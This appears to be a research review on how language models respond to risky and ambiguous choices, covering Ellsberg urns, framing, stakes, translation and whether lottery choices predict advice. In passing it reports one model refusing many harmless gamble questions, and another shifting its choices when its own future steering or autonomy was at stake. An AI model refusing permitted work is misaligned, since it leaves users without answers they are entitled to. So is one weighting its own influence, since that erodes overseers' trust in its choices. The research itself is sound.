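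To produce other attitudes, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave the agent a way to detect options its training hadn't covered. They trained 20 networks, each from a different random start, to choose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles were worth 1 point, white ones 0 and red ones −1. The networks' valuations of these urns converged because each urn has only one correct value. Training did not determine the value of a colour the networks had never seen, so their valuations of urns containing one differed.

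A separate top-level network made the final choice. For each urn, it received only the average and spread of the 20 valuations, not the marbles themselves, so it was hard for it to learn a response to one particular colour. The researchers trained it on urns that also held blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks. In different versions of the training, a blue marble was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points.

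The test used yellow marbles, which no part of the agent had encountered before. One urn held only white marbles, so it was worth exactly 0, and the other held a mix of green, red and yellow. For example, with four green, two red and four yellow marbles, the mixed urn is worth 0.2 points on average if yellow is worth 0, −0.2 if yellow is worth −1, and 0.6 if yellow is worth 1. An agent that considers these three cases equally likely takes the mixed urn, while one that plans for the worst case refuses it.

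As the number of yellow marbles in the other urn rose, agents that had lost points from blue marbles chose the white urn more often, and agents that had earned points from them chose it less often. The results were similar when the agents couldn't see the urns' contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws. In a small grid world, agents with good experiences of blue collected more of the unfamiliar grey marbles. Agents with bad experiences collected fewer grey marbles and also slightly fewer green ones, because avoiding both red and grey made the green ones harder to reach.

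It is less clear that these agents have an ambiguity attitude in Ellsberg's sense. The top-level network still maximises expected reward. It has learned to associate disagreement among the 20 networks with a loss or a gain, depending on its training, and it expects the same outcome from yellow marbles. That could simply be a belief about unfamiliar things. Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss Ellsberg's check for such beliefs, switching the winning colour, but do not use it in their experiments. Their experiments do show that a learned response to the unknown can carry over to things an agent has never encountered, and that the direction of the response depends on how earlier unknowns turned out.

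### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Developers don't set a reward for a particular attitude to ambiguity when they train a language model, so researchers can only learn its attitude by testing it. Tak and colleagues offered models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball won a prize, for example $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people usually do.

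The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, which answers without reasoning first, mostly chose by the position of the urns in the prompt, which made it look neutral. An even split can therefore come from neutrality, random answers or a habit of picking by position. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its answers changed a lot depending on whether reasoning was switched on.

Tak and colleagues also tested the effect of sadness, which seems to reduce ambiguity aversion in people. When they told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. When they instead added a pattern associated with sad text to the model's internal activity, it chose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. They describe the second result as a human-like shift towards neutrality, but simply making the answers noisier would also move the share of known-urn choices towards 50%.

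In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) also included Ellsberg's question among 16 standard questions they put to 12 models. These were a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The models chose between Ellsberg's two urns for a $20 bet on red and again for a $20 bet on black. The four large models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, gave the typical human answer in all 100 runs, choosing the known urn for both colours. None of the other five questions about preferences produced the typical human answer from all four models in every run.

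Bini and colleagues combine all six preference questions when they compare model families and versions. The newer large models gave the typical human answer about 27 percentage points more often than the older ones, and Gemini models gave it about 17 points more often than GPT models. Only one of the six questions concerns ambiguity aversion, and the others concern things such as possible losses and delayed payments, so we can't tell from these figures whether ambiguity aversion changes between versions or differs between families.

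The two experiments have different weaknesses. Tak and colleagues randomised the order of the urns but offered a prize only for red. Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours, but their published prompt always lists the known urn first. Buchanan and Foster found that many models strongly favour one label when they have no real preference, which is when a fixed order matters most. Bini and colleagues also put both bets in one request, so a model could repeat its answer for red when answering for black. Asking about each colour in a separate request, with the urns in both orders, would solve these problems. Testing newer models would also help, since those in the Bini study date from 2022 to 2024 and Tak and colleagues used open models, most of them small.

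### Other reasons to choose the known urn

An agent that is neutral towards ambiguity and thinks red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns. It still has to pick one, because neither experiment let it express no preference. Tak and colleagues allowed "Indifferent" as an answer in their tests of rational choice, but not here. When the agent is forced to choose, a tiny leaning, perhaps towards the option with the more complete description, can decide every choice, so the share of known-urn choices doesn't measure the strength of an aversion. Nor does it establish that the agent is irrational, because choosing the known urn for both colours contradicts Savage's theory only if the agent strictly prefers it.

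The sampling settings can also make a moderate leaning look unanimous. Tak and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produced the same answer. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and kept only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. Suppose a model would choose the known urn 76% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability rises to 0.76² / (0.76² + 0.24²), or 91%. If the temperature is applied first, as it usually is, the known urn alone passes the 90% threshold, so the sampler discards the other answer and the model chooses the known urn in all 100 runs.

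A few extra bets would help separate the explanations. In the table, the known urn has 50 winning balls out of 100 unless the column heading gives another number. The ambiguity-averse agent values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn the same as a 40% chance of winning. The agent that believes red is rare expects the unknown urn to hold 40 red balls.

| Reason for choosing the known urn when red wins | Black wins instead | Known urn has 45 winning balls | Whoever filled the unknown urn didn't know about the bet | Unknown urn has at least 60 winning balls |
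|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Breaking a tie | Known | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Belief that red is rare | Unknown | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Suspicion of whoever filled the urn | Known | Known | Either | Unknown |
| Reciting the textbook answer | Known | Probably known | Known | Known |

The proper way to resolve ties is to search for a matching probability, and the bet with 45 winning balls is one step in that search. An agent that was only breaking a tie switches to the ambiguous urn as soon as the known urn gets slightly worse. The ambiguity-averse agent keeps choosing the known urn until that urn has fewer than 40 winning balls.

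A belief that red is rare could explain the results of Tak and colleagues, since only red won. Their prompt gives no reason to think red is rarer, but it doesn't rule this out. The bet on black shows whether this explanation is right. The answers that Bini and colleagues collected make it unlikely for the four large models, unless those models just repeated their first answer.

The bet on black can't rule out suspicion, because a model may assume that whoever filled the urn put in few balls of whichever colour wins. Neither prompt says who filled the urn, a detail that made a difference to the people in Chen's experiment. For a language model, the prompt could say that a worker filled the urn for another purpose and knew nothing about any bet. It should not say that a computer picked the number of red balls at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, because although that would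 remove the suspicion, it would make the chance of red exactly 50%, and the bet would no longer be ambiguous. Tossing a coin to pick the winning colour has the same drawback.

Models may well be reciting answers, because the questions are so familiar. Bini and colleagues used the same numbers and colours of balls as Ellsberg did, and changed only the prize. Tak and colleagues halved the numbers. In the test in the table's last column, the unknown urn has at least 60 winning balls and the known urn has 50, so the unknown urn is better whatever its exact contents. No ambiguity attitude justifies choosing the known urn, so a model that does so is either repeating a familiar answer or misreading the question. A model that chooses the unknown urn could still be reciting when it answers the ordinary version, so it would be worth disguising that version too, for example as two crates of light bulbs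 with unusual numbers.

Reading a model's reasoning may help, but it isn't decisive. Tak and colleagues publish an example in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. The model wrote that the question was probably a test and decided to answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, but then it chose the $30.

### Words instead of numbers

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* studied odds expressed in words, using 14 phrases from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". The model chose between a stated chance of $100, ranging from 5% to 95%, and a chance of $100 described only by one of the phrases. The researchers asked each question 256 times and estimated the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. This estimate has the form of a matching probability, but for a phrase rather than an event.

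Some of the phrases are opposites. If an event is "highly likely", it is "highly unlikely" not to happen, so the values of the two phrases should add up to about 100%. They do for people, according to figures the paper takes from Belem and colleagues. The table shows rounded percentages, so some totals differ by a point from the sum of the values shown.

| | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Total | Somewhat likely | Somewhat unlikely | Total |
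|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 33 | 89 | 37 | 34 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 28 | 96 | 49 | 40 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 19 | 86 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 | 11 | 66 | 32 | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 3 | 98 | 46 | 22 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71 | 3 | 73 | 45 | 5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Every total for the models is below 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a "somewhat likely" chance of $100 as only about as good as a stated 5% chance. Values near 3% mean only that the model almost always chose a stated 5%, the lowest chance on offer. With an urn, totals below 100% would suggest ambiguity aversion.

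But the shortfall may have other causes. In the published prompt, the stated chance always comes first and has the label K, so a preference for that position or label would lower every value in the table. Some models also seem to handle the phrases poorly. Qwen2.5-7B valued "somewhat unlikely" above "somewhat likely", and in an earlier version of the test, with longer phrases, it preferred a 15% chance of $100 to one described as "extremely certain".

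Verbal probabilities also differ somewhat from ambiguity. Someone who hears that a prize is "likely" knows her chances only roughly, as she would with an ambiguous urn, but part of what she doesn't know is what the speaker means. A doctor who says "likely" may have exactly 70% in mind, and the patient could ask for the figure. The description of Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, is precise, and the missing fact is the number of red balls. So a model that values a "likely" prize as if its chance were 50% may dislike imprecise odds, or it may take the word to mean 50%. Asking the model in a separate conversation which number the word stands for would help to tell these apart.

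The researchers then replaced the percentages in their price lists with phrases and fitted prospect theory again for the five open models. When both options used phrases, γ rose above 1 for three models and fell for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66, while the loss aversion parameter λ rose from 1.21 to 1.82. The researchers reported no interpretable pattern in these changes and concluded that prospect theory parameters depend on how a prompt expresses the odds.

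Some of the change may have occurred simply because the phrases didn't always match the numbers they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, the paper lists "somewhat likely" as the replacement for 10% and "almost certain" for 90%. The model's own values for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, as the paper does, they become about 32% and 68%, a very different lottery from the original.

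Stating the chance of winning as a numerical range would avoid both the vague words and the need to match them. A prompt could say that the chance is between 30% and 70% and that nothing more is known about it. This wording is clear but leaves the odds partly unknown, and a bet against the same event also has a chance between 30% and 70%. If a model values each bet only as much as one with a stated 40% chance of winning, the low values can't come from how it reads a word such as "likely".

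## Do the estimates survive changes of wording, format and stakes?

Most of the newest models tested give nearly the same certainty equivalent for a simple gamble when its wording or format changes, but many become more cautious when the stakes rise or when they choose for a person. Almost all of the evidence comes from gambles with known odds, usually 50/50, so it concerns a model's overall caution under risk. It shows little about whether w(p) keeps its shape, and nothing about ambiguity.

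What a shift in an estimate means depends on what was changed. If the same prompt gets different answers when repeated, the difference is sampling noise, and more repetitions will average it out. If a researcher rewords the prompt without changing the gamble, a stable preference should produce the same answer, so a shift counts against the estimate. But if she raises the prize from $10 to $10 million, or says that a pensioner will bear the result, a sensible agent may well choose differently, and a shift means only that one estimate isn't enough. Studies of "framing" often mix rewordings that leave the gamble unchanged with changes of substance.

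### One gamble, many versions

The broadest test is the benchmark that Mikaelson and colleagues published in November 2026 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In its basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens are abstract points with no stated use. The researchers offered the model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and fitted a logistic curve to its choices to estimate the certainty equivalent.

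They then vary whether the model answers with a letter, in a structured data format or in free text, which option comes first, and whether the eleven sure amounts come in separate prompts or all together. They also rewrite the text in 37 structural variants, for example by turning "50% chance" into "5 in 10 times", by putting the options in a table, or by imitating a lawyer, a drill sergeant or a game-show host. The 31 semantic variants are the original prompt and 30 versions that each add one sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a financial adviser will review the answer.

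Some of these changes add information that could matter to the choice. Two of the structural variants tell the model that its goal is to maximise its tokens, which is close to telling it to follow expected value. Some of the added sentences say that most people choose the certain amount, or that the model's tokens convert into computing credits. A model that changes its choices in response may simply be using this information.

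The table shows how many tokens the certainty equivalents of four models moved. The figure for repeat runs is a standard deviation. The other figures are the differences between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, leaving out the most extreme fifth of the rewordings and added sentences.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
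| Rewordings | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Added sentences | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Order of options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate or together | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

These scores are spreads, so a higher number means a less stable model. Claude Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as substantially more stable than the others. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens, or about 15% of the gamble's expected value, depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, while those of the other three models hardly changed.

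The format affected whether Claude Opus 5.5 answered at all. Mikaelson and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. It also refused up to a third of requests about some gambles with no story attached. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 requests.

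### Why 9.49 counts as neutral

The same researchers ran the task on fifteen OpenAI models, varying only the format, the order, the presentation and whether the model explained its thinking. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, close to the human benchmark of about 7.5, to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The averages for the smaller models changed less regularly across versions, with GPT-4.1 mini at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutrality.

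A score of 9.49 counts as neutral even though the gamble's expected value is 10. An agent that maximises expected value takes the gamble over 9 sure tokens and takes 11 sure tokens over the gamble, but at exactly 10 the options tie and a neutral agent can choose either. If it always takes the sure 10, its answers switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the certainty equivalent near the midpoint, 9.5. An agent that always took the gamble at the tie would score about 10.5. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested usually took the sure amount at a tie, so we should expect a neutral model to score 9.5.

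The list is too coarse to show more than that. An agent with no probability weighting and the 1992 utility exponent of 0.88 values the gamble at 20 × 0.5^(1/0.88), or 9.10 tokens. It therefore also chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes the sure option at 10, and it gets the same score as an exactly neutral agent.

For the same reason, a rewording can have an effect even when the spread is zero. For example, a rewording that lowered the certainty equivalent from 9.9 to 9.1 would leave all eleven answers unchanged. The near-zero scores in the table show that most rewordings moved those three models' certainty equivalents by less than a tenth of the expected value. The three models are still much steadier than Opus 5, but a list with smaller steps around 10 would be a harder test.

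### Higher stakes

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had even odds of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, and the sure amounts rose in steps of 2.5% of that value. The table shows roughly how much of the expected value each model would give up to avoid the risk.

| | At $10 | At $10 million |
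|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 8% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

The models chose against the gamble's expected value even though the prompt stated it, so poor arithmetic can't explain their caution. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure what does. The models may have learned the pattern from text about people, who also become more risk averse when they play for larger real sums, or post-training may have made the models more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

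The 1992 formulas can't reproduce this pattern because power utility makes the certainty equivalent grow in proportion to the payoffs, so the agent gives up the same percentage at every stake. With the median human parameters, that percentage is just under 10%. Someone who fitted prospect theory to Gemini 3.8 Flash at $10 would predict that it values the largest gamble at about $9.5 million, a million dollars more than it does. A different value function could fit the whole range, but a researcher would need data from several stakes to estimate it.

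Growing more cautious as the stakes rise can be reasonable. For most people, the first $5 million would change far more than the next $10 million. A large investment fund that makes many such bets has less reason to pay for safety. The change in caution can cause problems if a client tests a model with small sums and then trusts it with large ones.

### Choosing for someone else

The benchmark also varies who receives the tokens. The model chooses for itself in one version. In the others, it chooses for a human or another AI system and has to estimate what that recipient would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents for the same 50% chance of 20 tokens.

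| | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

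The first five models were more cautious for a human than for themselves, and the other four made no meaningful distinction. A shift towards caution is reasonable because the prompt asks for the human's preferences and people tend to be risk averse. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 came close to the 7.5 tokens that the 1992 medians imply. GPT-5.6 was perfectly stable only because it made exactly the same choices for a human as for itself.

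When each token was worth $10 to the human, some models became even more cautious. Their certainty equivalents fell by 0.67 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3's rose by 0.39, and GPT-5.6 still took the gamble over anything less than its expected value. Opus 5's choices for the human didn't change, but its choices for itself became about one token more cautious when its tokens determined how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness.

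### Does stability come from calculation?

GPT models became more consistent and closer to risk-neutral over the same generations. Mikaelson and colleagues hypothesize that both changes came from the models acting more often on a calculated expected value. If so, the consistency would not be evidence of a settled attitude to risk, because a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded.

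One piece of evidence is that early GPT models were closer to neutral when they explained their thinking before answering, and when they saw all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make the calculation easier. But presenting amounts together can make a model's answers more linear even when there is no expected value to calculate. Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad single wins and losses of up to £12 would feel. When each amount came in its own prompt, the ratings of GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 grew very slowly with the amount, with exponents of about 0.2 or less. When all the amounts came in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly linear. The effect of explaining is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the effect of seeing the amounts together.

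Mikaelson and colleagues also examined what the models wrote in 13,538 replies that went against expected value. The replies came from an older and a newer model in each of seven families, and two language models from other developers classified them. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies and rarely got it wrong, so the older ones could generally do the arithmetic. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 set the result aside because of details of the situation more often than their successors did. Among the replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A written explanation may not reveal what produced a choice, but these replies suggest that the change is in how models use expected value rather than in their ability to calculate it.

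The hypothesis has the most trouble explaining scenarios with a threshold, where a low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were risk averse in these scenarios, yet rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the gamble's worst outcome and 1 its best. In comparable scenarios where the low outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers now suspect that any single clear rule produces stable answers, whether the rule is "maximise expected value" or "never cross the threshold".

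These two rules are hard to tell apart at even odds. If closing a bridge would do great harm, a model that weighs the harm will also refuse a 50% chance of closing it. The rules would lead to different choices if the chance of closure were one in a thousand and the possible benefit large, but the benchmark contains no such gamble.

### When the gamble comes with a story

The benchmark has thirteen longer scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. To measure the effect of the story, Mikaelson and colleagues compare each model's choices in a scenario with its choices in bare gambles of the same size and spread. Including the token tasks, they tested 21 conditions. The setting shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 of them, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 and GPT-4o's in 10. It shifted the choices of their newer counterparts, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, in only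 one.

In that one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a sure return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with even odds. The benchmark treats a sure 7% as the neutral point, but over ten years the risky fund's average final value equals that of a steady return of about 8%. A model that accepts less than 7% is therefore even more cautious than its score suggests. The models' stated reasons are sensible: a pension fund has fixed obligations, and a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them.

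Claude Opus 5 still responded to many settings, always by becoming more cautious. It shifted most in scenarios about an AI system's own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. Its answers could also differ between repetitions of the same prompt. When the sure return was 5%, it chose the sure fund in one published reply and the risky fund in another, although it calculated the same compounded returns in both.

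### Gains and losses

In the best-known kind of framing experiment, the researcher describes the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tried this with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario offered three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. The points stood for things like territory, market share or a lead in a match. Each model answered each version 25 times.

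Most of the effects were large, but they went in both directions. In a championship match, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind, and the safest play 89% of the time when the scores were level. In a border dispute, they chose the middle option, a military response, 75% of the time when the text stressed losing territory and 33% when it stressed gaining it. In a career decision the pattern reversed, and they took the guaranteed job 87% of the time when their industry was declining and 42% when the text described new opportunities. In a business merger, their choices hardly differed.

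Most of these frames change the facts as well as the wording. A team 15 points behind with two minutes left gains nothing from a guaranteed half point, whereas a tied team could win the title with it. Someone in a collapsing industry has a good reason to take a guaranteed job. A model could respond to both situations without treating gains and losses differently in general, which would also explain why the direction of the effect varies.

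The design also exaggerates small preferences. All three options have the same expected value, so a slight influence from the text can decide every answer, as it can in a forced choice between Ellsberg's urns. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the framing effect. A researcher could measure it by varying the certain amount and seeing how far the switching point moves between frames. If the models switched at 0.49 points in one frame and 0.51 in the other, the effect would be real but trivial.

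Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problems in mathematical notation. The difference between gains and losses disappeared. The models reported indifference in nearly every run, and when he required a choice, they chose the certain option in all 399 valid answers. The indifference is less informative than it looks because, in the replies he quotes, o3 starts from a linear value function, apparently supplied by the problem, which makes the three options equal by definition. The forced choices are another example of a preference for certainty when options are tied.

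The two models that reasoned before answering were no less affected by the stories overall than the other three. This fits the explanation based on ties, since calculating expected value correctly doesn't determine which option to choose when the expected values are equal.

Second-price auctions offer a cleaner test because the best bid doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Bidding lower never reduces the price a winner pays, but it can lose her an item she would have been glad to buy. Since rewording the auction's description doesn't change the best bid, any change it causes in the bids is a change in the bidders' errors.

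In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran such auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, for items worth up to $49. With the ordinary description, bids averaged $2.67 below the true value. The gap grew to $3.44 when the prompt gave the bidder an initial sum and described outcomes as losses from it, and was $2.51 when all outcomes were described as gains. These effects differed between models. A plain explanation of the payment rule had a larger effect, cutting the gap to $1.13. It covered what happens if the bid wins or loses and the fact that the bid doesn't determine the price. The researchers chose older models because these still make mistakes. More capable models already bid close to the true value, so there is little error for framing to change.

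### Irrelevant images

In Zheng's experiment, where cheerful images made models take more risk, each model chose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 and a bad one had a 25% chance, and the model had to infer from past payments which kind it faced. A risk-neutral investor should buy the stock only if the probability that it is good is above 80%. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, this takes at least two more $10 payments than −$10 payments, because a difference of one raises the probability only to 75% and a difference of two raises it to 90%.

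Before each choice, Zheng showed the model an image and asked it to describe the past experiences the image brought to mind, telling it that the image had nothing to do with the investment. Risky choices rose by 16.8 percentage points, while the models' stated probabilities stayed almost unchanged. The rise persisted when Zheng replaced "stock" and "bond" with neutral labels, and when he told the models to base their choices on their own probabilities.

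The effect seems to come from the text that the model wrote about the image. Once Zheng accounted for the mood of that text, the image was no longer significantly associated with the choice. In the main design, he asked the investment question straight after the image and the probability question later. When he moved the probability question to just after the image, the image affected the stated probability as well as the choice. This weakens the conclusion that images change choices but not beliefs, because the mood may influence whichever answer comes next.

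All eight models in the main experiment were GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The GPT-5 models reacted less, which fits the trend in the token gamble. The result is still a concern for agents that work in long conversations, where a cheerful or gloomy passage from an unrelated task may remain in the context when the agent faces a risky decision.

### Changing the language

Two studies found that translation changed the models' answers, even though it should be a harmless rewording. Payne repeated the border dispute in French. In the loss version, the models took one of the two risky options 75% of the time in both languages. In the gain version, they did so 60% of the time in French but 33% in English. The effect of the frame was therefore about 42 percentage points in English and 15 in French.

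In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and o1-mini in English and Chinese to play people who had answered lottery surveys in Hong Kong and Nanjing. They estimated the risk aversion parameter r, which is 0 for a risk-neutral agent.

| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
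| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The only large change was in GPT-4o's estimate on the Nanjing survey. There, the safer lottery paid 2 or 1.6, the riskier one paid 3.85 or 0.1, and the chance of the better prize in each rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. An agent with the English estimate switches to the riskier lottery when that chance reaches 60%. An agent with the Chinese estimate switches at 80%, so it turns down the riskier lottery at 70%, even though that lottery is worth 2.7 on average and the safer one 1.9. The estimate for the people surveyed implies a switch at 50%.

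These figures describe how the models imagine a city's residents would choose, which may differ from how the models would choose for themselves. The Chinese prompt was also a single translation, so the change could come from particular phrases rather than the language. Testing several translations of the same price list would separate these explanations. The test is also worth repeating on newer models, since both of these date from 2024.

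### Beyond even odds

For most of the recent models, a researcher can probably rely on one clear description of a small gamble if she presents the options in both orders. For Claude Opus 5, she should use several wordings and formats. For any of these models, she should measure risk attitudes at more than one stake and state who bears the result, because changing either still shifts the risk attitudes of several leading models.

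These results don't show that a weighting function would be equally stable, because the benchmark used only even odds. A model whose answers are stable at 50% may be less stable at 1%, where a possible jackpot or disaster could more easily outweigh the calculation. In the experiments described earlier, replacing stated odds with past payoffs or verbal phrases shifted the fitted γ, but those changes also altered what the models knew about the odds.

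Ambiguous bets may be the least stable. If models are stable because they calculate expected values, they should be less stable when the prompt gives no probabilities. Even moderate instability would matter for these bets. Claude Opus 5's largest spread, 1.46 tokens, is about 7% of the 20-token prize. If a change of format moved all of a model's matching probabilities by 7 percentage points in the same direction, the ambiguity aversion index b would move by about 0.15, roughly the total aversion measured in the American physicians and other adults.

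## Do lottery choices predict how a model handles risk elsewhere?

In the broadest test so far, lottery choices did not predict how risky a language model's advice was, but answers to a questionnaire did. A smaller study found that most models kept the same order, from cautious to bold, across three simulated tasks, but it included no lotteries. Both studies concern predictive validity, which is how well a measure's scores forecast behaviour outside the test. Stable scores don't guarantee predictive validity, because a model can give the same certainty equivalent however a lottery is worded and still handle risks to patients or portfolios differently than its lottery choices suggest.

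### The human precedent

Lottery tasks have predicted people's risk taking elsewhere poorly. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk taking in 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questionnaires about attitudes, lotteries and other tasks (mostly for real money), and questions about risky activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The activities had an average correlation of 0.03 with the tasks and 0.13 with the questionnaires. The tasks also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.08 on average.

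Even 0.13 is weak, and part of the questionnaires' advantage may come from people describing themselves consistently, since the reports of activities were also self-descriptions. Noise also lowers the tasks' correlations with activities. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from 579,114 people and estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for reports of activities and 0.25 for tasks. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.50 between a task and an activity would show up as 0.50 × √(0.25 × 0.60), or about 0.19.

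When Frey and colleagues corrected for noise, the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained, although the correction is unreliable for the noisiest tasks. They also suggest that the usual prizes may be too small to reveal people's real attitudes. With a language model, a researcher can average away much of the noise by repeating each question. If the model's lottery choices still don't predict how it handles risk elsewhere, noise is a less plausible explanation than it is for people.

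### Questionnaires, lotteries and dilemmas

The closest counterpart for language models is *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, by Fish, Sosa and Murthy. They tested 54 models from six developers and kept the 29 that answered at least 95% of a set of basic questions about risky choice correctly and gave consistent answers when asked the same question again. The results describe only the more coherent half of the models. They also recruited 840 people, of whom 547 passed similar checks for attention and comprehension.

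In the main questionnaire, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities, such as taking a skydiving class or disagreeing with an authority figure. The lotteries were price lists, worded for the models as a user's request for advice. For the third kind of test, 254 of the people wrote 508 dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

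Each model wrote answers to the dilemmas, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which of two answers gave the riskier advice. Its judgments matched people's in 66% of cases, compared with 39% expected by chance. Each model also rated, from −2 to 2, how much it preferred an answer by the risk-tolerant Grok 4.20 to one by the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. The people who had written the dilemmas rated the same kind of pair.

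The questionnaire explained 28% of the variation between models in which advice they preferred, but only 1.7% of the variation between people. The small-stakes lotteries explained 4.7% for models and 0.1% for people, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The questionnaire also predicted how risky the models' own written advice was, but neither the small-stakes nor the large-stakes lotteries did. For people, the questionnaire didn't predict how risky their written advice was. The table gives the scores of five of the models, with negative lottery scores indicating caution.

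| | Questionnaire | Small lotteries | Large lotteries | Riskiness of written advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −0.013 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −0.043 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −0.017 | −0.39 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −0.033 | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.37 | −0.043 | −0.06 | −0.68 |

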